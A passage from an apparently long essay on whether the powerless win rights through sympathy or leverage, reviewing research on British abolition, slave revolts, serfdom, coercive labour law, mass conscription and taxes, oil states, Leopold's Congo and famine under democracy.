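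Kaufmann and Pape conclude that the wish to reform England drove the campaign more than concern for a universal human community did. But the two motives are hard to separate cleanly. Slavery could only anger God if it wronged the slaves, and Kaufmann and Pape also report that Dissenters condemned it for keeping Africans, who were also God's children, from salvation. The campaigners may have worried about particular sins because they sympathized with the victims, and felt urgency because they feared God's anger.

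Only about thirty members of the House of Commons were firmly committed to abolition before 1806. Kaufmann and Pape attribute their success to a "saintly logroll". In ordinary logrolling, two factions vote for each other's favourite measures. The "Saints", as the abolitionists were called, would not compromise on slavery and disagreed with one another about everything else, so they had no votes to trade. But their cause was popular, so a party that helped them could share the credit. The Tories and the Whigs also both preferred making concessions to the Saints rather than to each other.

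By 1792 around 390,000 people had signed petitions against the slave trade, and the Commons voted to end it, but the Lords shelved the bill. Then the French Revolution frightened conservatives into opposing nearly all reform. Parliament didn't abolish the trade until 1807. By then Britain had destroyed French and Spanish naval power at Trafalgar, and Napoleon had brought back slavery, so opposing it no longer looked French. Conservatives may have hoped abolition would make their rule look more legitimate. Still, fear of revolution had delayed the ban by more than a decade, though it seems to have helped electoral reform in 1832.

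After the Reform Act, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of the electorate. In May 1833 abolitionists delivered petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters in Britain. From 1835 the two main parties were so evenly matched that Dissenters could often decide which one governed. The enslaved now had allies whose votes could decide elections, and this seems to explain better than any growth in sympathy why governments kept the naval campaign going.

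Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) gives more weight to conviction. It summarises a study by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who examined parliamentary votes on ending the patrols and found that members supported the patrols mainly for ideological reasons. The two accounts may be compatible, since Dissenters would have voted for men who shared their views.

### A navy that nobody could stop

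At their peak, around 1850, the patrols took up more than 14 per cent of the Royal Navy's fleet. They captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but according to Gwee and Tan the patrols reduced the trade only modestly. Slavers could change flags, and the navy had no right to search a country's ships without that country's agreement.

The decisive change came in Brazil, the largest remaining market for slaves. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil gave in within a few months. But Britain backed down to the United States in 1841, when Americans objected to having their ships stopped, and again in 1858, when it feared that the United States might seize Cuba.

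So a balance of power protected slave traders who sailed under the American flag, while Brazil's weakness helped to end its slave trade. Checks on power can protect people who do harm as well as their victims. But Britain did not always use its power so benignly. It annexed Lagos in 1861, partly in the name of suppressing the slave trade, and went on to conquer much of Africa.

### Did the rebels change votes in Parliament?

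Some historians credit abolition mainly to the enslaved. Gott (2020) argues in *Slave rebellions in the Caribbean hasten the end of slavery* that decades of revolts, ending with the great uprising in Jamaica, forced the government to act. Leon-Ablan (2024) tests a version of this claim with statistics in an unfinished draft, *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*.

He argues that a revolt hurt slave owners financially by destroying buildings and crops, raising the cost of security and making slaves a riskier investment. Owners in Britain, who already found it difficult to sell property in the Caribbean, then had reason to welcome abolition if the government would pay them for it. The Marquis of Chandos, chairman of the West India lobby, declared himself an abolitionist in early 1833 and later claimed compensation for 379 slaves.

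Leon-Ablan counted how many slave owners in each of 192 English and Welsh borough constituencies held slaves in colonies that had large revolts between 1823 and 1832. People in Britain could not have predicted where a revolt would break out, so he treated a town's exposure to revolts, such as whether its owners had invested in Jamaica or Barbados, as close to chance. After allowing for the number of owners, changes in sugar exports and other factors, he found that MPs for more exposed towns were more likely to side with the abolitionists in 1833.

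He estimated that without the revolts, between 37 and 43 fewer constituencies would have supported the abolitionists, nearly half of the 89 that did support them in at least one vote. He got similar results when he compared owners from the rebellious north-west of Jamaica with owners from the rest of the island. He also used the ruggedness of each colony as an instrumental variable, because rebels can hide more easily in mountains.

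The votes are a problem for his explanation. The final bill passed its second reading unopposed, so Leon-Ablan used seven other votes from June and July 1833 for which lists of the losing side survive. In four of them, the abolitionists tried to refuse, reduce or delay the £20 million for slave owners. In the other three, they opposed the terms of "apprenticeship", under which freed slaves had to keep working for their old masters for several years. An owner who had come to support abolition because of the money and the labour would have wanted his MP to vote against the abolitionists.

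There are other reasons for caution. The estimated effect of owning slaves is about as large for St Vincent, which had no large revolt in the period, as for Jamaica, though the St Vincent estimate is much less certain. Leon-Ablan's series of Jamaican slave prices shows a fall after a smaller revolt in 1823 and 1824, but ends before the great rising.

Revolts may also have weakened slavery by provoking the planters into brutal reprisals. After the Jamaican rising, planters' militias killed hundreds of black people and burned Baptist and Methodist chapels. Kaufmann and Pape think that reprisals like these disgusted much of the British public. If so, provoking the planters helped the rebels' cause, but it would have achieved little if nobody in Britain had cared.

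### Manufacturers with little to lose

Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, connect abolition with the rise of people who disliked slavery and did not live off it. In their model, a group joins the campaign if

Δπ × (v − y) > c

Here v is the value the group puts on ending slavery, y is the income it would lose, c is the cost of campaigning, and Δπ is how much its support would raise the chance of success. Suppose that v is 5, y is 1 and c is 1. If the group's support would raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points, its expected gain is 0.8, which is less than c, so it does not join. If the group grows richer and its support would raise the chance by 30 points, the expected gain is 1.2 and it joins, even though its values have not changed. Planters, whose y is larger than their v, never join.

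To test this, Figueroa and Fouka mapped about 12,000 anti-slavery petitions from some 9,000 parishes in England and Wales. Parishes on coalfields tended to industrialise as the country burned more coal. Petitioning grew about 19 per cent more in the parishes with the most coal than in those with none. Because the study followed the same parishes over time, lasting differences between places cannot explain the result. Parishes with medieval water mills, another early source of industrial power, showed a similar pattern.

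But other things also changed in industrial districts. Methodist chapels spread quickly in many of them, and the main analysis doesn't adjust for these chapels, though it does adjust for Quaker meeting houses. Figueroa and Fouka also use streams and slopes suited to water mills as an instrumental variable, but the resulting estimate is about twenty times their simple one, which is hard to believe.

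The evidence about individuals is more direct. About 8 per cent of Manchester's manufacturers, but 0.5 per cent of its textile workers, can be found on the town's surviving petition of 1806. In the Parliament of 1833, members with industrial interests were 27 percentage points more likely than others to vote with the abolitionists at least once, after allowing for party, religion and the character of their constituencies. Members with links to slave ownership were about 21 points less likely to do so, which is another reason to doubt that slave owners were behind the abolitionist votes.

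Financial interests do not fully explain members' support for abolition. Only 7 per cent of members with aristocratic titles had links to slave ownership, compared with 30 per cent of merchants, but the titled members were no keener on abolition. Industrialists also spoke more often in terms of harm and fairness, even when debating other subjects. Figueroa and Fouka take this as a sign that industrialists had different values, though speeches are weak evidence of what members valued.

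Opposing slavery also cost the industrialists little money. Only one manufacturer in the Commons had links to a plantation, and ending slavery in the Caribbean did not threaten the cotton mills, which by then ran mainly on cotton grown by slaves in the United States. Manchester went on buying that cotton until the American Civil War interrupted the supply.

### Haiti

In Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, the enslaved freed themselves. They made up nearly nine-tenths of the population when they rose in August 1791. Two years later, Britain and Spain were at war with France and invading the colony, and the French commissioner Léger-Félicité Sonthonax badly needed soldiers. He already disliked slavery, but only then did he declare the slaves of the northern province free. In 1794 the revolutionary government in Paris abolished slavery throughout the French colonies.

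France kept the promise only while it needed to. In 1802 Napoleon sent armies to regain control of the Caribbean colonies. In Guadeloupe, French troops crushed the resistance and restored slavery, which lasted until 1848. In Saint-Domingue, the former slaves had a large and experienced army, and yellow fever killed much of the French force. The former slaves won and declared Haiti independent in 1804. People in both colonies had received their freedom under the same decree, but only those who could defend it by force kept it.

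The Haitians' victory did not end slavery elsewhere. History Reclaimed, a campaigning history website, points out that the number of Africans transported and the price of slaves kept rising after the revolt began. The ruin of Saint-Domingue's plantations gave planters in Cuba and elsewhere a strong reason to grow more sugar.

Even after their victory, the Haitians faced claims from their former owners. In 1825 France sent warships and demanded 150 million francs to compensate the colonists, in return for recognising Haiti's independence. Haiti had to borrow from French banks to begin paying. France later reduced the sum, but the debt burdened the country for decades.

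### The American Civil War

In the United States, slave owners were too powerful for people who sympathised with the slaves to outvote or buy out. British planters, by contrast, had only 12 to 19 reliable supporters in the Commons by 1833. American slave owners controlled the governments of 15 states, and abolishing slavery nationally would have taken a constitutional amendment approved by three-quarters of the states. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that only war could have defeated the American slave owners.

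Eleven of those states left the Union after Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860, although he had promised not to interfere with slavery where it already existed. Lincoln first tried to pay owners to free their slaves, as Britain had done. In March 1862 he calculated that less than half a day's spending on the war would buy the freedom of every slave in Delaware, at $400 each, and that 87 days' spending would free every slave in all the loyal slave states and Washington, D.C. The states turned him down. Congress did pay owners in Washington, where it had direct authority, to free about 3,000 people.

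During the American Civil War, enslaved people began to escape to the Union army, depriving the South of workers and offering the North their labour. Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation of January 1863 declared the slaves in rebel territory free and opened the army to black men. About 180,000 served, and Lincoln came to believe that the North could not win without them. Abolitionists had argued for decades that slavery was wrong, and Lincoln agreed, but he justified the proclamation as a military necessity. The Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery throughout the country in 1865, after a war that had killed at least 620,000 soldiers, and most owners received no compensation.

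Compensation followed slave owners' bargaining power fairly closely. In Britain, they were too weak to save slavery but had enough allies among the propertied men in Parliament to insist on payment, over the objections of most abolitionists. Owners in the American South were strong enough to refuse compensated emancipation, then lost the war and received no compensation. None of these governments paid the enslaved for their labour.

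### What sympathy needed

The British case shows that people will bear real costs for strangers who have no power over them. But sympathy was not enough without political opportunity, which came from a friendly ministry and a pause in the fear of revolution in 1807, and from a reformed Parliament in 1833. Most campaigners also did not own slaves, and each household paid only a small part of the cost, which made abolition easier to support. In 1846, many of the same voters chose cheap sugar even though slaves grew some of it.

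Revolt seems to have been less essential to the ban on the slave trade than to emancipation, and it advanced emancipation most when the rebels had sympathisers in the ruling country. The rebels in Jamaica lost, but Parliament abolished slavery less than two years later. In 1844 the authorities in Cuba, a Spanish colony, responded to a slave revolt with savage repression, and the following year a law forbade searches of plantations for illegally imported slaves. Spain, unlike Britain, had no mass movement against slavery to turn the rebels' defeat into a scandal, and slavery in Cuba lasted until 1886.

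## What happens when rulers need their people more, or less

If people owe their rights to leverage, they should do better when the powerful suddenly need them more. One test is the Black Death, which reached western Europe in 1347 and killed at least a third of the population in about four years. Landlords still had all their land but far fewer people to work it.

After the plague, England's landowners tried to stop workers from earning more. In 1351 Parliament passed the Statute of Labourers, which capped wages at their pre-plague level and punished workers who left their employers early. Thirty years later, rebels marched into London and demanded an end to serfdom, which bound peasants to a lord's estate and made them work for him or pay him dues. Richard II agreed while the rebels were in the city, but took back his promise within three weeks. Serfdom still faded away in England over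 the next century or so, because lords desperate for tenants took in runaways from other estates and offered them better terms.

From the fifteenth century onwards, eastern European landlords in Prussia, Poland and Russia were often short of workers too, but they took away peasants' right to move and demanded more unpaid labour from them.

### Why scarce workers can end up less free

The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that a shortage of labor can cause serfdom. Where land is plentiful and people are few, a peasant can farm for himself, so a landlord must either pay him very well or stop him from leaving. Russia's rulers paid their soldiers and officials in land, which was worth little without peasants to work it. The state therefore helped these new landlords by gradually banning peasants from moving.

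Domar's theory fits Russia but not England. *Contagious Coercion* (2023) sums up the historian Robert Brenner's 1976 objection that western Europe lost a comparable share of its people to the plague, yet coercion there declined. Brenner thought the outcome depended on whether lords or peasants were stronger. Western villages had long managed their own affairs and could resist a lord together, while many eastern villages were newer and had weaker institutions.

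*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) presents a model in which labor scarcity can either increase or reduce coercion. An employer offers a worker a job and chooses how much coercion to use, such as by hiring guards, confiscating papers or befriending the local judge. A worker who refuses the job gets ū − g, where ū is what he could earn elsewhere and g is the harm the employer does to him before he gets away. If he accepts, the employer pays him when the work succeeds and can punish him when it fails. The probability of success, a, rises with the worker's effort.

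Each extra shilling's worth of coercion lets the employer cut the wage for success by a shilling. He pays that wage only when the work succeeds, so if it succeeds with probability a, he saves a shillings on average. Suppose g shillings' worth of coercion costs him g²/20 shillings. His best choice is then g = 10a, which is 5 shillings' worth if the work succeeds half the time and 9 if it succeeds nine times in ten. More effort makes success more likely, so employers who want more effort also use more coercion.

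How much effort an employer wants depends on the gap between the value of the worker's output and what the worker could earn elsewhere. Suppose a good harvest is worth 20 shillings and the worker could earn 8 in a town, a gap of 12. Then a plague makes food scarcer and raises the value of the harvest to 26. If the worker could now earn 10 in the town, the gap grows to 16 and the landlord uses more coercion. If he could earn 16, the gap shrinks to 10 and the landlord uses less.

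Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this may be why western and eastern Europe diverged. Western peasants could escape to towns that badly needed workers. Eastern towns were fewer and weaker, and western demand for eastern grain made each peasant's labour more valuable to his lord. This explanation is plausible, but they do not test it with data. Their model also takes the cost of coercion as given. That cost depends on laws and on how well peasants can resist, so the model is compatible with Brenner's explanation too.

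A coerced worker in the model is better off with a less productive employer, who gains less from forcing him to work hard. He has good reason to learn skills he could use elsewhere, and to avoid becoming more useful to his current employer. Better alternatives give him somewhere to go and make it less worthwhile to coerce him.

Being needed is therefore not enough to give people leverage. Jamaica's planters held their slaves by force because they needed them more than almost any employer has needed a worker.

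### Workers who went to jail for quitting

British court records show how employers behaved as their need for workers rose and fell. Until 1875, a manual worker who left before his contract ended was usually committing a crime. An Act of 1823 let magistrates sentence him to three months' hard labour. From 1867 they normally fined him instead, but could still jail him if he did not pay or refused to go back to work.

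Naidu and Yuchtman (2011), in *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, found that employers in England and Wales brought more than 10,000 prosecutions a year against workers for breach of contract between 1858 and 1875, more than the number for petty theft. Most employers wanted the worker back, and a threat of prison from the magistrate was usually enough to make him return.

Naidu and Yuchtman then compared 219 districts as the prices of textiles, iron and coal changed. When prices rose, employers wanted more labour and prosecuted more workers. By one estimate, a 10 per cent rise in the relevant price raised prosecutions by about 5 per cent in the county most dependent on textiles, and by about 3 per cent in counties that produced iron or coal. Prosecutions for begging and vagrancy, which the police brought, did not rise in the same way, so harsher magistrates probably do not explain the increase.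 A witness from the potteries told Parliament in 1866 that workers could have found better terms elsewhere because labour was scarce, but their yearly contracts stopped them from leaving.

Workers got the law repealed through politics. The Reform Act of 1867 had given many of them the vote, and the trade unions campaigned hard for repeal. Candidates from both main parties promised it in the 1874 election, and the next year Disraeli's Conservative government ended the criminal penalties despite opposition from employers who supported the party. In British India, where workers did not have the vote, employers could still have people punished for breaking a labour contract until the late 1920s.

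After 1875, wages rose faster in counties where employers had prosecuted more workers. In the simplest estimates, the extra rise was 1 to 1.5 per cent for a county with a fairly high rate of prosecution compared with an average one. Estimates that allow each year's wage to depend on the previous year's give an effect of only 0.2 to 0.35 per cent in a single year, but this would build up over time to between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent.

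Even these modest gains may overstate how much better off workers were. Naidu and Yuchtman argue that the old law let workers give up higher wages for steadier ones, since an employer who could keep his workers in good years could afford to keep them on in bad years. When coal owners replaced yearly contracts with monthly ones in 1844, the miners asked for six-month ones. After repeal, wages followed the ups and downs of trade more closely. Unions still had good reason to want the law repealed, because employers could also use it against strikers.

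### Russia frees the serfs and gets more unrest

In 1856 Tsar Alexander II told the nobles of Moscow that the government had better abolish serfdom before the serfs did so themselves. He freed the serfs in 1861. If frightened rulers make concessions because concessions prevent revolts, unrest among the freed serfs should then have fallen.

*Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* (Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen, 2015) examines more than 3,600 peasant disturbances in 45 Russian provinces between 1851 and 1871. It compares serfs with peasants on state land, who already had more freedom and whom the 1861 emancipation did not directly affect. In 1861 and 1862, former serfs refused to work, pay their dues or accept its terms about eight times as often as in the previous decade. Theft and violence roughly quadrupled. Neither rose among state peasants. The army used more than 80 regiments to restore order.

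The data come from Soviet historians who were looking for class struggle and may have searched hardest around 1861. But they wanted to find it among all peasants, and Finkel and colleagues get similar results using only the records of the tsar's political police.

The former serfs were angry because they had gained their freedom but not the land they farmed. They could buy most of it only if the landlord agreed, and would then owe the state payments for 49 years. Landlords drew up the charters that fixed each village's land and dues, and many kept the best fields. At the start of 1863, more than 73,000 charters were in force, and peasants had refused to sign about half of them. Of the 387 disturbances over liberation in 1861 and 1862, 350 were protests against its terms.

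Alexander feared the serfs, but he also depended on the nobles, because he had too few officials and surveyors to carry out the reform without them. Nobles had murdered his grandfather, Paul I, in 1801, partly because Paul had tried to guarantee serfs a minimum amount of land. The government appointed "peace arbitrators" to keep the charters fair, but chose them from the nobility. One of them, Leo Tolstoy, wrote that the local landowners wanted to thrash him.

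So the serfs had enough leverage to make the tsar act but too little to control what he did, and their share of seats in the zemstvo councils three years later followed the same pattern. From 1863, refusals were about a fifth below their pre-reform level. The reform may have worked in the end, or the soldiers may have frightened people into giving up. Finkel and Gehlbach point out in *Reform and Rebellion in Weak States* that the abolition of feudalism during the French Revolution, like the Russian reform, led to more unrest in the countryside.

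### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

Rulers came to need ordinary men even more once they could send millions of them to war. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014) traces the size of armies in thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. It attributes the growth of mass armies mainly to railways, which made it possible to move and feed enormous numbers of soldiers, and finds little sign that the French Revolution was a turning point.

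*The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2010) argues that these armies led to heavy taxes on the rich. In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918, and reached 94 per cent in 1944. *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) studies two centuries of inheritance taxes and finds very strong evidence that mass mobilisation raised them, but little evidence that extending the vote did. This fits poorly with Acemoglu and Robinson's model of the franchise, in which the rich fear democracy because poor voters will tax them.

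In *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, Scheve and Stasavage attribute the taxes to an argument about fairness. The argument is that if the state makes poor men risk their lives while the rich stay at home and profit from the war, it should tax the rich to make up for it. Scheve and Stasavage think governments tax the rich most when people find this sort of argument convincing.

Conscripts were in a strong position to demand fair treatment, although an appeal to fairness sounds closer to benevolence than to power. In 1917 much of the French army refused to attack, and mutinous soldiers helped to overthrow the tsar. The Cato Institute's *Taxing the Rich*, a critical review of Scheve and Stasavage's book, accepts that taxes rose with mass mobilisation but finds little evidence in the book that fairness was the reason. A more favourable review from the IMF (2016) still notes some apparent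 exceptions to the pattern. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, find that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where the elite lacked the economic resources to prevent it. If a sense of fairness had been enough, the wealth of the elite should have mattered less.

Soldiers also won votes and benefits. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, including many who had fought without being able to vote. In 1944 the United States promised to pay its veterans' college fees and offer them cheap home loans. It lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, while drafting teenagers to fight in Vietnam. But rulers did not reward everyone they needed. About a million Indians served overseas for Britain in the First World War. In 1919 Britain gave a small minority of Indians a limited vote, but it also extended its wartime power to imprison people in India without trial.

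By the late twentieth century, precise long-range weapons had made mass armies less useful. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and between 1980 and 1988 it cut its top income tax rate from 70 to 28 per cent. Scheve told Stanford News (2016) that he did not expect the high postwar rates to return, because drones and professional soldiers would probably fight future wars. But it had also become easier for the rich to move their money abroad, and many economists had come to think that very high tax rates did more harm than good.

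The vote and the welfare state outlasted the mass army. Rich democracies now spend a much larger share of their income on pensions, health care and other benefits than they did in 1960, when many of them still had conscription. People may have come to believe in these benefits, but governments also still needed workers to pay taxes and voters to keep them in office.

### Governments that live on oil

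The rulers of a rentier state need their people much less, because most of the state's income comes from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their work. A few thousand workers, many of them foreign, can run an oil field that pays for a whole government, and advanced AI might one day produce wealth with even fewer. The power explanation predicts that rulers with such income will share less power.

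Michael Ross found evidence of this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), a study of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and the share of Muslims in the population. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. Ross suggested that oil lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support, and pay for soldiers and police. It can also make a country rich without the changes in education and work that usually help people to organise.

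But poor and badly governed countries may depend on oil because they have failed to develop other industries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore followed countries over time, in some cases as far back as 1800, to see whether they became less democratic as their oil and mineral income grew. They found that the countries did not, and that resources sometimes seemed to help democracy.

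Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that this long view obscured a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had controlled most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments took over the oil fields as prices soared. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found that oil had made dictatorships less likely to become democracies since about 1980, but not before.

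This reply fits the power explanation well, because oil does not free a ruler from depending on his people if the money goes to shareholders in London or New York. It also narrows Ross's original claim. Oil seems to have helped dictators stay in power in recent decades, but there is much less evidence that it destroys existing democracies.

### Norway and Botswana

Norway was already a stable democracy with strong trade unions when prospectors found its first large oil field in 1969. The government puts its oil revenue into a fund and aims to spend only about 3 per cent of the fund a year. Taxes on the rest of the economy still pay for most public services, so Norway's politicians still need working taxpayers. They also set these rules while facing regular elections, so Norway's example doesn't show how a government would treat people it had never needed.

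Botswana is a harder case for the thesis. It was one of the poorest countries in the world at independence in 1966, and diamonds later provided much of the government's income. Its leaders spent a good deal of the money on schools, roads and clinics, and they kept holding elections. In 2024, after a slump in diamond sales had hurt the economy, the party that had governed since independence lost an election and handed over power peacefully.

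The personal decency of Seretse Khama, Botswana's first president, may have contributed to this. But the country's chiefs had traditionally governed through public assemblies where men could criticise them, and Khama's party relied on cattle owners who wanted secure property and honest government. People with less influence did worse. Around 1997 and 2002 the government moved San hunter-gatherers out of the Central Kalahari Game Reserve, and many of them had to go to court to win the right to return.

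### Why Gulf rulers are generous

The monarchies of the Persian Gulf give their citizens far more than most dictatorships do. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, citizens can usually expect free health care and education, cheap housing and a good chance of a well-paid government job. They pay no income tax and have little say in government.

Eibl and Hertog (2023) ask in *From Rents to Welfare* why some oil-rich rulers share their wealth and others keep it. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar oil and gas income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010, and the president's circle controlled the money.

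Oman's rulers had not always been generous. Sultan Said bin Taimur refused to spend the new oil money on his people and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people". In 1968 he gave 75 per cent of his budget to defence and 0.8 per cent to education. By then a rebellion in the southern province of Dhofar had become a Marxist movement that wanted to overthrow him. In 1970 a second group spread the fighting to the rest of the country.

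That July, Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British help. Within days Qaboos was planning schools and clinics. The country had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973, and the number of pupils rose from 750 to 10,000 in the second half of 1970. Oil let him increase military spending at the same time. His troops had defeated the rebels by 1976, but he kept expanding public services for decades.

British records suggest that Qaboos thought development would keep the country stable. They also show that he complained privately about his father Said's neglect of the people as early as 1966. He may have cared about them all along, but he did not take power until the rebels were threatening the dynasty. Said faced the same rebels and still would not spend, so a threat of revolt does not make every ruler generous.

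Eibl and Hertog tested the idea on countries around the world. In oil-rich countries that faced a serious movement to overthrow the government, secondary school enrolment was about 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than expected without the threat. Health care and education also became more equal, though the evidence on primary schools was mixed. They found no consistent improvement in countries without oil, or where the rebels wanted to secede rather than take over the government. Rulers seem to have spent money on their people when they could afford to and thought it would win support.

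The Arab uprisings of 2011 prompted more such generosity. Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of new spending on housing, jobs and benefits. Qatar raised its civil servants' basic pay by 60 per cent, although it had seen almost no protest. Its rulers may have been trying to prevent unrest, or sharing a windfall with people they liked. Qatar has so much gas and so few citizens that it can be generous to them without giving up much.

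The treatment of migrant workers is better evidence about rulers' kindness. Migrants make up nearly nine-tenths of the population in Qatar and the Emirates, and they built the cities. Both governments need migrants as a group but can easily replace any one of them and deport anyone who organises a strike. Under the *kafala* system, a worker's right to stay in the country depends on his employer, who for years could also stop him from changing jobs. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, the system made workers easier to coerce by taking away their alternatives.

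In 2011 the United Arab Emirates let migrants change employers when their contracts ended, without the old employer's permission. Suresh Naidu and two other economists found that pay rose for workers already there, though firms hired fewer new migrants and paid them less. Qatar abolished a similar rule in 2020, after trade unions and human rights groups had spent years using its preparations for the 2022 football World Cup to embarrass it. Some of these campaigners no doubt cared about the workers. The rulers had been able to afford better treatment for migrants for decades, but made their largest reforms under international scrutiny.

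## The same rulers and societies with and without checks

Oman and Equatorial Guinea differ in much more than the threats their rulers faced, so we can't be sure what made one ruler more generous than the other. King Leopold II of Belgium allows a closer comparison, because from 1885 to 1908 he ruled two countries at once. In Belgium he was a constitutional monarch who had to work with Parliament, but the Congo Free State, in central Africa, was his personal property.

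Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, calls this a nearly perfect natural experiment. In his theory, rulers look after the people whose support they need to stay in power. As in Lizzeri and Persico's model of the vote, a ruler who needs only a few supporters can pay them off, but one who needs many does better by providing things everyone can use, such as railways.

In Belgium, Leopold supported a large programme of public works in 1886 and an 1889 law banning the employment of children under 12. In the Congo, he made villagers collect wild rubber without proper pay. Roes (2010), in *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo*, describes this system in the territory of one company that leased forests from the state. Each man had to bring in four kilos of dry rubber a fortnight, and armed sentries flogged, imprisoned or shot those who fell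 behind. Soldiers also took hostages, burned villages and cut the hands off people they had killed, as proof for their officers. Leopold reportedly disapproved of cutting off hands because they were "the one thing I need in the Congo". Like Jamaica's planters, he needed workers badly, but his need gave the workers no leverage over him.

Bueno de Mesquita gives Leopold too much credit for reforms in Belgium. He says the king helped bring in compulsory primary education, which Belgium adopted only in 1914, five years after Leopold died. The reforms of 1886 and 1889 followed riots in which soldiers shot strikers. Only 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians could vote when Leopold came to the throne, and Parliament widened the vote in 1893 during a general strike. Belgian workers seem to have won reforms largely by frightening those in power, which the Congolese could rarely do to a king who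 never visited them.

Leopold may also have treated the Congolese worse because he was a racist. To test this, Bueno de Mesquita compares him with Mobutu Sese Seko, the Congolese dictator who took power in 1965 and also grew rich while his people stayed poor. Mobutu's rule shows that a ruler need not be a foreigner to plunder the Congo. But Mobutu took over a state that Leopold and the Belgians had shaped. He also killed far fewer people, even by Bueno de Mesquita's count, so racism could still have made Leopold's rule deadlier.

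Roes thinks historians pay too much attention to Leopold's character. The Free State was short of money and had few officials, who earned more when they collected more, and slave and ivory traders had already brought war to much of the region. France leased out forests in its part of the Congo on similar terms, with similar abuses, although it was a republic with an elected parliament. Its ministers had to please French voters, who did not include the people in the forests.

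### The death toll and the end of Leopold's rule

Nobody knows how many people died under the Free State. The first census, taken only in 1924, counted about 10 million people. The writer Adam Hochschild, in *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), suggested the population had fallen by about 10 million, or half. VoxEU repeats this estimate and also attributes it to the historian Jan Vansina. But by 2010 Vansina had dropped his earlier claim of a 50 per cent loss among the Kuba, one of the Congo's peoples. He now thought their numbers had grown until about 1900 and then fallen by a quarter, mainly because of disease.

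The demographer Jean-Paul Sanderson worked backwards from the better population data of the 1950s and concluded in 2020 that the population had fallen by between one and five million, with the lower end most plausible. Part of the fall came from missing births, and Romaniuk (2013), in *La démographie de la RD du Congo sous le régime du colonialisme*, attributes the depopulation mainly to infertility caused by disease. Forced labour helped to spread disease and left people too hungry and exhausted to resist it, so we cannot neatly separate the deaths caused by Leopold's rule from those caused by epidemics.

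Foreign campaigners helped end Leopold's rule. Missionaries reported the atrocities, and from 1904 the Congo Reform Association, led by the British journalist E. D. Morel, turned them into an international scandal. Most of its supporters had nothing to gain from the Congo, although Roes notes that the first protests came from European merchants whom Leopold had shut out of the rubber trade. In 1908 the Belgian Parliament took the colony from him and granted him 50 million francs in gratitude for his sacrifices.

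Historians disagree about how much changed in 1908. *The Crime of the Congo* (2023) argues that the slaughter ended only with the Free State. Roes finds little evidence that 1908 was a turning point in the Congo itself. In some districts, the rubber had run out or desperate resistance had already ended the system. In others, forced collection continued under the new government. Belgian voters could now punish ministers for a scandal, but the Congolese still could not.

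### Famine and the vote

Governments can also kill people by neglect. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. Rulers never starve in famines, he points out, so they need some other reason to prevent them. Elections and a free press provide one, because newspapers report the hunger and voters punish ministers who ignore it.

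India is Sen's main example. As a boy, he saw the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed between 1.5 and 3 million people under British rule. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), he calculated that Bengal had only about 5 per cent less food that year than its recent average. It had more than in 1941, when there was no famine. But the price of rice nearly tripled between December 1942 and August 1943, while farm labourers' wages rose far less. The government reserved cheap food for workers in Calcutta whom it considered essential to the war, and London sent much less grain than officials in India requested.

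India has had no famine on that scale since it became independent in 1947. When drought ruined harvests in the state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, the government gave nearly five million people paid work so that they could buy food. China, which had neither free elections nor a free press, lost perhaps 30 million people to famine between 1959 and 1961.

The comparison between British and independent India does not cleanly isolate the effect of checks on rulers. British India had no famine on the scale of 1943 in the three decades before it, because officials had learned to open relief works when crops failed. In 1943 they never formally declared a famine, which would have obliged them to open relief works. Independent India later had better seeds and, in the drought of 1966, huge shipments of American grain. The historian Cormac Ó Gráda thinks Bengal was shorter of food than Sen allowed,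 which would make the war more to blame for the famine and prices less.

Bengal had an elected provincial government in 1943, but most of the landless labourers who starved could not vote for it. So the case still fits Sen's argument if a democracy counts as functioning only when the people at risk can vote.

Giving people the vote may not be enough to protect them. Sudan had an elected government in 1988, when famine killed perhaps 250,000 people in the south. In *Famine Crimes* (1997), Alex de Waal describes how militias allied with the government had driven southerners from their homes and raided their cattle. The government was at war with southern rebels, and few of its voters were likely to punish it for what happened in the south.

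Sen has also argued that famines usually strike a small minority, so the hungry seldom have enough votes to bring down a government unless other voters care what happens to them. If he is right, elections work against famine partly by giving sympathetic people a way to punish the government. They work less well against suffering that does not make news. Jean Drèze and Sen calculated in 1989 that India's normal death rate was far enough above China's to cause more deaths every eight years than China's famine had.

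### Louisiana after the soldiers left

In 1867 the United States Congress made the defeated southern states let black men vote, and the army enforced the order. Some 2,000 black men held public office in the following decade. But northern voters grew tired of the effort, and in April 1877 President Rutherford Hayes withdrew the soldiers who were protecting Louisiana's Republican government. *The Louisiana Story* (1961), by the US Commission on Civil Rights, describes what happened next.

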